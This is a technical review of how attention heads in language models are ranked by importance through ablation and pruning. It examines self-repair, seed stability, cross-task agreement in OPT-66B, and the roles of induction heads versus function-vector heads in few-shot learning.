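- **Normalisation.** Before computing its prediction, the model rescales the residual stream according to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what the other components wrote. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as rough.

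The second mechanism may be common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even when nothing is ablated.

It is debatable whether the ablation score is wrong in the case of erasure, since the head's net contribution to the intact model is 0.3. But the score is weak evidence of what the head does, and a head that does essential work can look dispensable if a backup head takes over when it is ablated.

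Self-repair can change the ranking because it doesn't shrink every score by the same fraction. Rushing and Nanda found that it varied greatly between heads, and between tokens for the same head, and was sometimes strong enough that removing a useful head improved the prediction. They also observed informally that induction heads don't seem to be repaired. If so, an ablation ranking could place induction heads above equally important heads that have backups. A head might also do the same job on two tasks but have a backup on only one, which would make the tasks look less alike than they are.

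Rushing and Nanda think the most important heads should usually remain identifiable, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that they stay near the top even after a large drop in their scores. Heads near a top-k cut-off are the most likely to be misplaced.

### Why single-head scores do not add up

If two heads can each do a job alone, removing either may lower accuracy by 1 point, while removing both may lower it by 40. A ranking by single removals would then put both heads near the bottom. In other cases, one head passes information to a second, so removing either stops the process and removing both does no further harm.

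Bair and colleagues used two searches to find five heads whose removal would do the most damage. One took the five heads that did the most damage when removed individually. The other, a greedy search, removed the most damaging head, retested the remaining heads without it, and repeated this until it had removed five. If the heads' effects added up, both searches would choose the same five, apart from noise. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the heads chosen by the greedy search did more damage on all four tasks: 55.4 points against 47.9 on GSM8K, 20.0 against 17.0 on coding, 59.3 against 43.4 on rhyming, and 87.5 against 59.9 on producing swear words.

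When Bair and colleagues removed the regression's top five GSM8K heads one after another, the losses were 28.1, 2.6, 3.1, 5.8 and 8.8 points. If the heads' effects were additive and the ranking were correct, each loss would be no larger than the one before. Instead, the losses grew from the second head to the fifth, which means that the heads interact, that the regression put the last few in the wrong order, or both. The first head stands out clearly, but the order of the other four is doubtful.

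### Training the model again

A ranking describes one trained model. If developers train the same design again on the same data from different random starting weights (a different seed), the new model may perform equally well but depend on different heads.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 small language model designs, most of them 50 times and those the size of GPT-2 small 5 times. For each head in one run, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern, on a set of prompts, in the same layer of every other run. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity of these best matches was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were generally the least stable in the deeper designs. Even 0.70 indicates less agreement than it seems to, because attention weights are never negative, so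 the similarities can't be negative either, and because the search always keeps the best match.

The similarity between matched heads fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which is discouraging for tasks with long inputs, although 50 tokens is still far shorter than a long document. When Bali and colleagues ablated heads one at a time, the poorly matched heads tended to matter more in the later layers, though the correlations were small and noisy. Training with weight decay, which keeps the weights from growing too large, made heads considerably more stable in the deeper models and barely changed their performance. The study matched heads by where they attend, so it doesn't show whether a head and its match would rank similarly on a given task.

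Head numbers cannot be compared between separately trained models. A layer adds up its heads' outputs, so swapping all the weights of head 3 and head 7 in one layer would not change what the model computes, but it would swap the two heads' places in every ranking. Training does not favour one numbering over another, so the random starting weights determine which head takes on which role. Correlating two models' rankings by head number could therefore give a value near zero within each layer even if the models worked identically. To compare rankings across models, researchers have to match heads by behaviour first, or compare something that does not depend on numbering, such as the depth at which the important heads occur. Head numbers can be compared between a model and its fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning starts from the same heads and keeps their numbers.

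## Rankings across few-shot and zero-shot tasks

The first tests of whether head rankings transfer compared datasets for the same or similar tasks. Bansal and colleagues later compared 14 tasks in a single model, OPT-66B, with zero, one and five worked examples in the prompt.

### Two datasets for one task

Michel and colleagues zeroed one head at a time in two models and measured how much performance changed on two datasets per model. The first model translated English into French, and they tested it on news articles and web comments. The second was BERT, a 144-head model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They tested it on one dataset with the same kinds of text as its training data and another with different kinds. In both models, the heads' effects on the two datasets had a correlation above 0.5, and the heads that mattered most on one dataset tended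 to matter most on the other. Michel and colleagues took this as a sign that the most important heads are "universally" important.

This is a weak test because the task never changes. A head that helps to translate English into French should help with both news and web comments, and each model was trained specifically for its one task. The correlation of 0.5 is also hard to interpret because it compares raw effects, not ranks, so a few heads with large effects could account for most of it. On the other hand, most heads, when removed individually, had effects too small to distinguish from noise, which would have lowered the correlation.

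*Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) scored BERT's heads on datasets for several tasks, using gradients to estimate how much each attention connection contributes to the model's decision. The scores had strong Pearson correlations between datasets for similar tasks, which suggests that agreement depends on how similar the tasks are. But this study also used models fine-tuned for their tasks. Few-shot prompting avoids the need for fine-tuning because one unchanged model can do many tasks.

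### Fourteen tasks in OPT-66B

Bansal and colleagues' tasks include ReCoRD, a long reading task in which the model picks the name missing from a sentence about a news article. In COPA, the model picks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. In Winogrande, it picks which of two nouns fits a blank. The other 11 tasks include school science questions, everyday physical reasoning, and judging whether a text supports a statement.

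For each task and each number of examples, they ranked all 4,608 heads by a gradient score based on the log-probability of the correct answer. They then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the lowest-ranked, until 90% were gone. They tested the model after each step and did not recalculate the scores.

Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were removed. With five examples in the prompt, the average over the 14 tasks was 59% for the intact model, 57% with 60% of the heads removed and 53% with 70% removed. Guessing would score somewhere in the mid-thirties on this mix of tasks, so the 6-point loss at 70% is about a quarter of the intact model's margin over guessing. On two tasks, CB and WSC, zero-shot accuracy rose when 70% of the heads were removed, but their test sets have only about 60 and 100 questions, so some of that rise may be chance.

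### How closely the rankings agree

Every pair of tasks had a positive Spearman correlation with a p-value below 0.01. That threshold means little with 4,608 heads, since any coefficient above about 0.04 passes it. The lowest coefficient was 0.099, between ReCoRD and the science questions of OpenBookQA with no examples. The highest was 0.49, between two yes-or-no tasks with one example: one about the senses of words (WiC) and one about what pronouns refer to (WSC). Averaging the published coefficients shows how far ReCoRD stands apart from the other tasks:

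| Examples in the prompt | Average of the 78 pairs without ReCoRD | Average of the 13 pairs with ReCoRD | ReCoRD and COPA | ReCoRD and Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

ReCoRD may differ partly because of what its score measures. In Amazon's *llm-interpret*, the code released with the paper, the correct answer to a ReCoRD question is a whole sentence with the name filled in, while the answer to a BoolQ question is "yes" or "no". A head that helps the model write a fluent sentence could therefore score well on ReCoRD and poorly on BoolQ. This can't be the full explanation, because Winogrande is also scored on the rest of a sentence and its correlation with ReCoRD is among the lowest.

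When the prompt contains no examples, rankings seem to agree more between tasks of the same kind. In COPA, Winogrande and OpenBookQA, the model continues a short text, and the rankings for these tasks have an average correlation of 0.42 with each other. In BoolQ, CB, MultiRC and RTE, the model makes a judgement about a passage, and the average is 0.39. Between the two groups, the average is 0.28. With five examples, the between-group average rises to 0.38, about the same as within the passage group. One possible reason is that five-example prompts resemble each other whatever the task, since each contains a repeated pattern that the model has to continue. This grouping comes from looking at the coefficients, so it needs testing on other tasks and models.

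Changing the number of examples alters the ranking of heads almost as much as changing the task does. Bansal and colleagues correlated each task's rankings at different numbers of examples and averaged the results over the 14 tasks. The averages were 0.39 between zero and one example, 0.37 between zero and five, and 0.41 between one and five, which they describe as non-trivial overlap. Correlations between different tasks with the same number of examples are only slightly lower, averaging 0.34 to 0.36 even with ReCoRD included.

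There are two possible explanations for this. The rankings may be noisy, in which case the tasks are more alike than they appear. If 0.41 were the reliability of a ranking, the attenuation formula would put the true correlation between two average tasks near 0.9. Alternatively, the model may rely on different heads when it has more examples. Ranking the heads twice on the same task, with the same number of examples but new prompts, would distinguish between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

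The positive correlations may also reflect differences between layers more than differences between heads in the same layer. For every task, the important heads were mostly in the middle layers. Two rankings that both put middle-layer heads above the rest would correlate positively even if they ordered the heads within each layer at random. Heads that do little on any task would also raise the correlation. Correlating the rankings within each layer would show how much they agree apart from layer differences, but the published coefficients cover all the layers together.

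### Pruning one task by another's ranking

Bansal and colleagues also tested transfer by removing heads. For COPA, Winogrande and ReCoRD, they pruned the model by the task's own ranking, by the other tasks' rankings that correlated most and least with it, and by a ranking averaged over all 14 tasks. Reversing the approach of cross-task ablation, they removed the heads that mattered least to another task to see whether the task being tested could also do without them.

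With no examples in the prompt, removing up to half of the heads barely affected performance on any of the three tasks, whichever task's ranking set the order of removal. The half of the heads that ranks lowest on ReCoRD is therefore largely dispensable for COPA and Winogrande, despite correlations of only 0.13 between the rankings. This is good evidence that the bottom of a ranking transfers. Without a random ranking for comparison, however, it is unclear how much of the result depends on which heads were removed and how much on the model's ability to lose half of them.

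At 70%, the results diverged, and accuracy on COPA and Winogrande fell sharply when the heads were removed in ReCoRD's order. The pruned model still had the 1,382 heads that ranked highest on ReCoRD, so some of the 3,226 removed heads must have been needed for COPA and Winogrande. The fall is therefore evidence against the paper's interpretation, which is that the heads important for ReCoRD are also important for the other two tasks. ReCoRD's top heads may still matter to those tasks, but showing this would require removing those heads.

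The paper's stronger evidence for its interpretation is how many top-ranked heads the tasks share. Of the top 30% of heads for ReCoRD, 71% are also in the top 30% for COPA and 76% are in the top 30% for Winogrande, compared with 30% expected by chance. But about 400 of COPA's top 1,382 heads are still missing from ReCoRD's list. Losing them could explain the fall, so high overlap is compatible with poor transfer.

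The gap between rankings was smaller with one example and had faded with five. Bansal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the important heads converge across tasks as the number of examples grows. The correlations also rose, but only to 0.20 for COPA and 0.23 for Winogrande, still among the lowest in the study. A low correlation over the full ranking was therefore a poor predictor of whether one task's ranking could be used to prune heads for another.

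These curves are fairly coarse because Amazon's plotting script uses results only at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of heads removed. The fall on COPA and Winogrande could therefore begin anywhere between 50 and 70%. COPA's test set has 100 questions, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points. A sharp fall is still convincing with that much error, but a gap of a few points between two rankings could be noise.

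### One ranking for every task

If the same heads matter to most tasks, a single ranking should work for all of them. Bansal and colleagues built one by averaging each head's score over the 14 tasks, then tested it on two tasks that were not in the average. On MathQA, a set of math word problems, pruning by the averaged ranking gave accuracies within 1 to 2 points of pruning by MathQA's own ranking. The averaged ranking did less well on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage.

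The MathQA result is weaker evidence than it seems, because OPT-66B can hardly do the task. The questions have five possible answers, so guessing scores 20%, and the model's accuracy stayed between about 20% and 26% throughout. No choice of heads could have lowered it by more than a few points, and a difference of 1 or 2 points is a large part of that range. LAMBADA is a better test because the model gets well over half of the items right, and guessing would score close to zero, since the model has to produce the word itself instead of choosing among options. The averaged ranking did worse on LAMBADA, where there was more room for a difference to show.

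When Bansal and colleagues removed 70% of the heads in the zero-shot setting, accuracy on ReCoRD was higher with the averaged ranking than with ReCoRD's own, a result they call surprising. This would make sense if the single-task rankings are noisy, because averaging over tasks reduces noise. It could also mean that gradient scores are a poor guide to removing thousands of heads at once. In either case, a task's own ranking is not necessarily the best one for that task, so matching its accuracy is not a demanding test of another ranking.

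### Figures that are hard to reconcile

The overlap of 71% between ReCoRD and COPA does not fit easily with their correlation of 0.13. Suppose that each task's heads fall into a top 30% and a remaining 70%, and that the order inside these groups is random. If the ranks run from 0 to 1, the top group averages 0.85 and the rest average 0.35, a gap of 0.5. Two unrelated rankings would have 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of all heads in both top groups. ReCoRD and COPA have 0.3 × 0.71 = 21.3%. The covariance between the two sets of ranks is this excess multiplied by the square of the gap. Evenly spaced ranks from 0 to 1 have a variance of 1/12, so dividing by the variance gives

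$$\rho \approx 12 \times (0.213 - 0.09) \times 0.5^2 \approx 0.37$$

The same calculation gives 0.41 for Winogrande, where the overlap is 76%, but the reported coefficient is 0.13 in both cases. A coefficient of 0.13 implies an overlap of only about 44%.

The assumption of random order could be wrong. The coefficient for COPA would drop to 0.13 if the order inside the groups were strongly reversed between the two tasks, with a correlation of about −0.75. It could also drop that far if the heads that are in only one task's top group were mostly near the very bottom of the other task's ranking. Both patterns are possible but would be strange, and the paper doesn't mention either. A mix-up between settings would not explain the gap, because the coefficients for these pairs are no higher than 0.23 with any number of examples.

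The averaged ranking raises a similar problem. An average of 14 sets of scores should resemble each set more closely than the sets resemble each other. If the scores on every task had the same spread and an average correlation of 0.34, the average would have a correlation of about $\sqrt{(1 + 13 \times 0.34)/14} \approx 0.62$ with each task. With no examples, the reported coefficients between the average and each task are 0.22 to 0.40, about the same as between two single tasks. Amazon's code takes a plain average, so tasks with larger scores count for more. That would lower the average's correlation with some tasks but should normally raise it with the tasks that dominate, and no task exceeds 0.43 with any number of examples. Very uneven scores can lower the rank correlation between an average and its parts, so the low coefficients don't prove there is an error.

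The paper does not discuss either discrepancy. The released code contains scripts but no importance scores, so checking the figures would require scoring OPT-66B's heads again. If the overlap is right and the coefficient is too low, ReCoRD in particular may not be an outlier, because it would resemble COPA about as much as two average tasks resemble each other. Until someone checks, the coefficients are safer to use for judging which tasks are more alike than for measuring how alike they are.

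### What the tasks leave out

The study provides no evidence about long-context retrieval, because OPT-66B accepts at most 2,048 tokens, less than a twentieth of the longest inputs in Wu and colleagues' needle tests. Even a long reading task such as ReCoRD involves only a news article. The study also doesn't test chain-of-thought reasoning or prompts with more than five examples.

The tasks are also alike in form. Nearly all are multiple choice, and the evaluation counts the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Tasks may need some of the same heads just because they share this form. The poorer result on LAMBADA, where the model has to predict a word without being given options, fits this explanation, but one task is too few to establish it.

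Bansal and colleagues say they do not fully understand why most heads seem unimportant or why the important ones overlap across tasks. They found that some of the important heads are induction heads, but they do not claim that this is why those heads are important. They still attribute in-context learning to a common, task-agnostic subset of heads, as does *Do large language models really need all those layers?*, Amazon Science's summary of the study for a general audience. The pruning results support the weaker conclusion that many heads are dispensable for all of these tasks.

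### Evidence from newer models

The same summary suggests that OPT-66B has so many dispensable heads because its developers trained it on too little text, and that it would be interesting to repeat the analysis on newer models. Developers have since trained models on far more text relative to their size. If the explanation is right, those models may have fewer dispensable heads, and their rankings could agree across tasks either more or less than OPT-66B's do.

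Later pruning studies bear on this only indirectly. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each head by ablating it and measuring how much the model's loss rises. It finds that the distribution of importance across heads varies strikingly between models, so OPT-66B's 70% may not apply elsewhere. Removing a head occasionally causes a huge loss on a few examples, so the paper uses each ablated model's median loss over examples, which gave more stable rankings than the mean. It does not compare rankings between tasks.

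*High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) chooses heads by depth, removing them from the upper layers of four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and rescaling what remains. Over 27 tasks, this worked better than several established pruning methods that need no retraining. A rule that ignores the task can therefore be useful for many tasks. But the paper doesn't compare this rule with rankings made for each task, so it doesn't show how much better task-specific rankings would have done.

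*LLM Modularity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an attempt to prune language models so that they lost the ability to write code but kept their other abilities, and the reverse. The attempt partly succeeded, and the author tentatively concludes that attention heads are more general across tasks than feed-forward layers are. This agrees with the shared heads in OPT-66B, but separating coding from everything else is too coarse a test to show whether head importance rankings are similar for two tasks.

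## The heads that carry few-shot learning

Researchers have proposed two kinds of attention head as the basis of few-shot learning. Induction heads copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, while function-vector heads convey what the task is. Bansal and colleagues found induction heads among the important heads in OPT-66B, but this was before anyone had described function-vector heads. When every head is scored for both roles, few heads rank near the top for both, and few-shot accuracy depends mainly on the top function-vector heads.

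### How an induction head works

Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches the word "Mrs" again. An induction head makes "Dursley" more likely to come next. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the token after it, so "Dursley" already contains information about the first "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the induction head uses that information to attend to "Dursley" and raises its probability.

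The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. It can also mislead the model. Olsson and colleagues tested models on the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after induction heads formed during training. Once the heads had formed, the models were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

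Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens: it attends to the token that would come next if the repetition continued, and its output makes that token more likely. Yin and Steinhardt score only the attention. They draw 50 random tokens $r_1 \dots r_{50}$, repeat them as $r'_1 \dots r'_{50}$, and add up the attention that a head pays from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence:

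$$S_I = \sum_{i=1}^{50} A(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$$

They divide this by the head's total attention to get a score between 0 and 1, then average it over 1,000 random sequences. The score involves no ablation and no real task.

### How a function-vector head works

On the prompt "dogs → bark, lions → roar, ducks →", a function-vector head writes a vector that represents the task, here naming an animal's sound, and later parts of the model apply it to "ducks". Yin and Steinhardt measure this in three steps, using a method from earlier work by Todd and colleagues:

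1. Run the model on many correct prompts for one task and average the head's output. The queries differ, so the average mostly reflects the task and not any particular answer.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, as in "dogs → roar, lions → bark, ducks →", so that the examples no longer show the right relation.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt with the head's output replaced by the average from the correct prompts.

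The function-vector score is the resulting gain for the correct answer $y$:

$$S_{FV}(h) = f(\tilde{p} \mid h := \bar{a}_h)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar{a}_h$ is the head's average output on correct prompts, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is how strongly the model predicts $y$. This score is causal, but it measures whether the head can help the model predict $y$ from a shuffled prompt, not whether the model needs the head on an intact one. Yin and Steinhardt average it over 37 tasks with 100 prompts each, so their function-vector ranking is already a general ranking for few-shot tasks.

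As a check, they added up the average outputs of the top 2% of these heads and inserted the sum into the model a third of the way through its layers. This restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling in every model except Pythia 2.8B.

### The 2022 case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in models of any size. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage grew from under 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4 during a short period early in training, the same period in which induction heads formed.

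One-layer models never showed the jump, as the theory predicts, because an induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues then changed the attention mechanism so that it could find each token partly by the token before it, which makes induction possible in one layer. With this change, one-layer models improved too.

The strongest evidence came from ablations in small models made only of attention layers, where removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the advantage. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, and they described the evidence there as correlational. They also pointed out that something else could have developed at the same time, such as a general ability to combine the work of several layers. For large models, the claim was a well-supported hypothesis that still needed a causal test.

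### Induction heads against function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt ran that test on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They first compared the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven models, the two sets had no heads in common. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15%.

Four of the 12 models have fewer than 150 heads, so their top 2% is at most three heads. An overlap of 5 to 15% is impossible with so few heads, so these four must be among the seven models with no overlap, and their zeros are weak evidence. In a model with 1,024 heads, an overlap of 5 to 15% is one to three heads out of 20, compared with 0.4 expected by chance.

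Despite this small overlap, the two scores are related. In most models, the top function-vector heads scored around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. Anyone who removes a large set of induction heads will therefore also remove some function-vector heads, and may wrongly attribute their effect to induction.

Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by *ablation with exclusion*. To test induction, they removed the heads with the highest induction scores but spared any in the top 2% for function vectors. To test function vectors, they did the reverse. They mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads and measured accuracy with ten examples in the prompt. The 19 test tasks were separate from the 26 used to choose function-vector heads for this experiment, although four of the 19 were variations on tasks in the original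 collection.

Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads lowered it even more. But when heads that also ranked as top function-vector heads were spared, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads still did serious damage when the top induction heads were spared. The gap between the two kinds of head widened as models grew. In the 70-million-parameter model they mattered about equally, so results from small models are a poor guide to which heads matter in large ones.

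This is strong evidence against induction heads being the main basis of few-shot accuracy in the larger models. Self-repair could in principle hide their importance, but Rushing and Nanda informally observed that induction heads tend not to be repaired. The evidence that function-vector heads work independently of induction is a little weaker. Exclusion spares only the top 2% of induction heads, so many of the removed function-vector heads may still have had fairly high induction scores.

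The experiment is also evidence of transfer, because heads chosen on 26 few-shot tasks mattered on 19 others. But the ranking was averaged over 26 tasks, which gives it an advantage over a ranking from one task, and the result doesn't show that any two of the tasks would produce similar rankings.

### Two measures of in-context learning

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations with exclusion on 10,000 ordinary texts, using a version of Olsson and colleagues' measure, the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. The order reversed in models of roughly 345 million parameters and up, where removing induction heads reduced this fall more than removing function-vector heads did. The difference shrank as models grew.

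Which heads matter for "in-context learning" depends on whether the phrase means few-shot accuracy or loss that falls over the course of a text. Olsson and colleagues noted both meanings in 2022 and chose falling loss as the more general one. Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers comes from this choice.

A likely reason for the difference is that long texts repeat names and phrases, so copying becomes more useful as a text goes on. In few-shot tasks that ask for antonyms or capital cities, the answer usually has to come from what the model learned in training. If this is right, induction heads should matter more in few-shot tasks whose answer is in the prompt, such as picking the first item in a list.

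Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads of the seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had started with high induction scores, which then declined. No head moved the other way. A ranking made early in training could therefore pick out heads for their induction behavior that later matter as function-vector heads.

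Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether the same heads do both jobs, but find this hard to reconcile with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads that are not top induction heads. Neither account is complete, because few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads did, and some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

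### Does a high induction score mean that the model needs the head?

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction heads through training. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters either on natural text alone or on natural text mixed with short snippets meant to teach copying. In one version, each snippet was a sequence of 20 random tokens followed by the same sequence. All models of the same size used the same amount of training compute.

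At the two smaller sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers and in slightly greater numbers. Few-shot performance did not consistently improve. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text alone did best on a set of 19 simple few-shot tasks.

Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, which in layers of 12 to 24 heads has to mean a single head per layer. The table gives the percentage change in the average score on the 19 tasks, with an equal number of random heads for comparison:

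| Model size | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With copying snippets: induction heads removed | With copying snippets: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Sabry and Belz conclude that training on copying creates induction heads that the model depends on less. The smallest models support this well, because the snippets spread induction over more heads but removing the top ones did much less harm. The other sizes are less convincing. At 0.5 billion parameters, the gap between removing induction heads and removing random ones was larger with the snippets (14.1 points) than without them (10.4). At 1 billion, the natural-text model had both the higher induction scores and the larger loss from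 removing the heads, so the model with higher scores also depended more on its induction heads. A gain of 17% from removing random heads also suggests that the smallest models' results are noisy.

Removing induction heads did more harm than removing random ones in every model in the table, but this does not necessarily contradict Yin and Steinhardt. Sabry and Belz did not spare function-vector heads, and none of their models is larger than the sizes at which Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads could matter. The same caution applies to an earlier result that Sabry and Belz cite, in which Crosbie and Shutova found that removing a small share of induction heads cut the benefit of few-shot examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks.

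### Recognising a task and learning it

Even within few-shot learning, different heads may support different abilities. Given a prompt with film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", the model has to recognise that the answer should be one of those two words and learn which kind of review goes with which word. Earlier work had named these abilities task recognition and task learning. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for separate heads behind them in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*.

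They scored heads by what they write. To turn the residual stream into predictions, the model compares it with a vector $u_y$ for each possible word $y$. The vectors for the task's labels define a small subspace, and $P$ projects a head's output $a_h$ onto it. The recognition score is the length of that projection. The learning score measures how far the output favours the correct label $y^*$ over the other labels $y'$, relative to that length:

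$$\mathrm{TR}_h = \lVert P a_h \rVert \qquad\qquad \mathrm{TL}_h = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a_h \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\lVert P a_h \rVert}$$

Yang and colleagues applied these scores to six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters and seven classification datasets, covering sentiment, question types, subjectivity and whether one statement follows from another. Each prompt had eight examples. They then removed the 3% of heads that ranked highest on each score and recorded accuracy and how often the model answered with any allowed label.

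In Llama-3-8B, removing the recognition heads cut the share of answers that were allowed labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell sharply too. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of allowed labels by only about 10%, so the model still usually gave an allowed label but was worse at choosing the right one. The other models showed a similar pattern, so the two scores appear to identify heads with different functions.

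The rankings for recognition agreed much better across the 21 pairs of datasets than the rankings for learning. Yang and colleagues give exact figures for a prompt that combines two tasks, such as "France, big → Paris, small", where the model names a capital and then an antonym. The Spearman correlation between the two tasks was 0.84 for the recognition scores and 0.30 for the learning scores. The published overlaps work out to about 51% of the top heads for recognition and 31% for learning. Both are far above the few per cent expected by chance, so even the learning heads are partly shared.

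Some of this contrast may come from how the scores are defined. The recognition score is a length, so a head that writes large vectors can score high on every task. The length also has no sign, so a head that pushes all the labels down scores as high as one that pushes them up. The learning score divides by that length, which removes the effect of size but can make the score erratic when the length is small. This noise might explain part of the low correlation between tasks.

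Ablation gives firmer evidence. In the combined prompt, removing one task's recognition heads considerably reduced performance on the other task, while removing its learning heads had little effect, despite the 31% overlap. Yang and colleagues also identified the recognition heads for SST-2, a set of film reviews, and tested models without those heads on the other six datasets. In the three Llama models, accuracy fell to nearly zero on two datasets that ask whether a statement follows from a text, where the labels are words such as "true" and "false". It fell less on two others. The effect was weaker in the Qwen models. In Yi-34B, the ablation reduced accuracy only slightly on MR, another set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. If the heads for one sentiment dataset can fail to transfer to another, recognition heads are not universal even within classification.

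The ranking of recognition heads may depend more on the type of label than on the task. When Yang and colleagues replaced the usual labels with numbers, so that "negative" became "0" and "positive" became "1", removing the original recognition heads had little effect.

Induction heads resembled recognition heads in this study. On average, the top 10% of induction heads ranked in about the top 20% for recognition but only around the middle for learning, where random heads would fall. Removing either kind did similar damage. These findings are compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's results because the two studies define "induction head" differently. Yang and colleagues score a head by its attention to the example labels when the model is about to answer, rather than by its attention on repeated random tokens. This score can pick up any head that gathers information from the labels, possibly including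 function-vector heads, which they did not exclude.

All seven datasets have a fixed list of labels, which makes recognition especially important. Yang and colleagues also tested an open-ended task, in which models wrote film reviews with a given sentiment. In most models, adding the learning heads' average output to a prompt without examples improved the reviews more than adding the recognition heads' average output. On the classification datasets, the recognition heads' output had generally worked better. A ranking made on classification tasks may therefore miss heads that matter when the model writes freely.

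### Giving examples or giving instructions

A user can also state the task as an instruction, such as "give the opposite of this word", with few or no examples. If a model needed the same heads for both kinds of prompt, a head ranking based on few-shot prompts would also apply to instructions.

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Causal Head Gating*, using a method that adjusts all the heads together. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and tune the gates to make the correct answers as likely as possible, leaving the model's weights unchanged. A gate might stay near 1 because the head helps or because it makes no difference, so they tune the gates twice, first with slight pressure towards 1 and then towards 0. A head facilitates the task if its gate stays high under pressure towards 0, and interferes if its gate stays low under pressure towards 1.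 If the gate follows the pressure both times, the head is irrelevant.

To separate the heads needed for examples from those needed for instructions, Nam and colleagues tuned one set of gates on the heads of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to ruin performance on prompts with ten examples while preserving it on prompts with an instruction. They tuned the gates on five simple word tasks and tested them on a sixth, holding out each of the six tasks in turn. Few-shot accuracy on the held-out task fell to zero, while accuracy with instructions usually stayed well above zero. Gates tuned for the opposite effect usually preserved few-shot accuracy and ruined performance with instructions.

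The separation was not always clean. When the task was turning singular nouns into plurals, gates meant to preserve few-shot learning lowered few-shot accuracy only from 98% to 92%, and cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to zero. But gates meant to preserve performance with instructions still cut it from 98% to 21%. Nam and colleagues suggest that the heads for understanding a task and for carrying it out may partly overlap. Because the gates were tuned to find a separation, the experiment shows that a suitable choice of gates can disable one ability and mostly spare the other, but not that ordinary importance rankings for the two would look very different.

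A single set of gates is also an unreliable guide to the importance of individual heads. Nam and colleagues tuned gates ten times from different random starts, for four Llama models and three types of task. Over all the tasks, 84% of heads facilitated or interfered in at least one run. But at most 1.5% of heads facilitated in every run on syntax tasks, compared with 18 to 38% on mathematics tasks. Different sets of heads can apparently do the same task, so a head may rank high in one run and be irrelevant in the next.

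Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found that the two prompting styles had more in common when they looked for a different kind of head. They converted each head's output directly into the words it most strongly promotes. On prompts asking for a country's capital, some heads produce words like "city", which name the task rather than the answer. A head counted as a *lexical task head* if at least one of its top ten words came from a list of words describing the task, on at least 10% of the prompts in a given style.

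Across 17 tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt gave examples or instructions. To test whether the heads also served the same function in both cases, the researchers took their average outputs from one kind of prompt, amplified them, and inserted them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Outputs from both kinds of prompt had similar effects, recovering between 10% and 90% of performance depending on the task.

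This does not contradict the separation that Nam and colleagues found. Function-vector heads seem to be specific to the prompting style, since Davidson and colleagues (2025), cited in the paper, found that instructions and examples produce function vectors through mostly different heads. Lexical task heads are a separate group, and where they recover only 10% of performance, other heads must account for most of the performance. The 73% figure also depends on hand-picked word lists and a lenient threshold, and it measures shared behaviour rather than shared importance.

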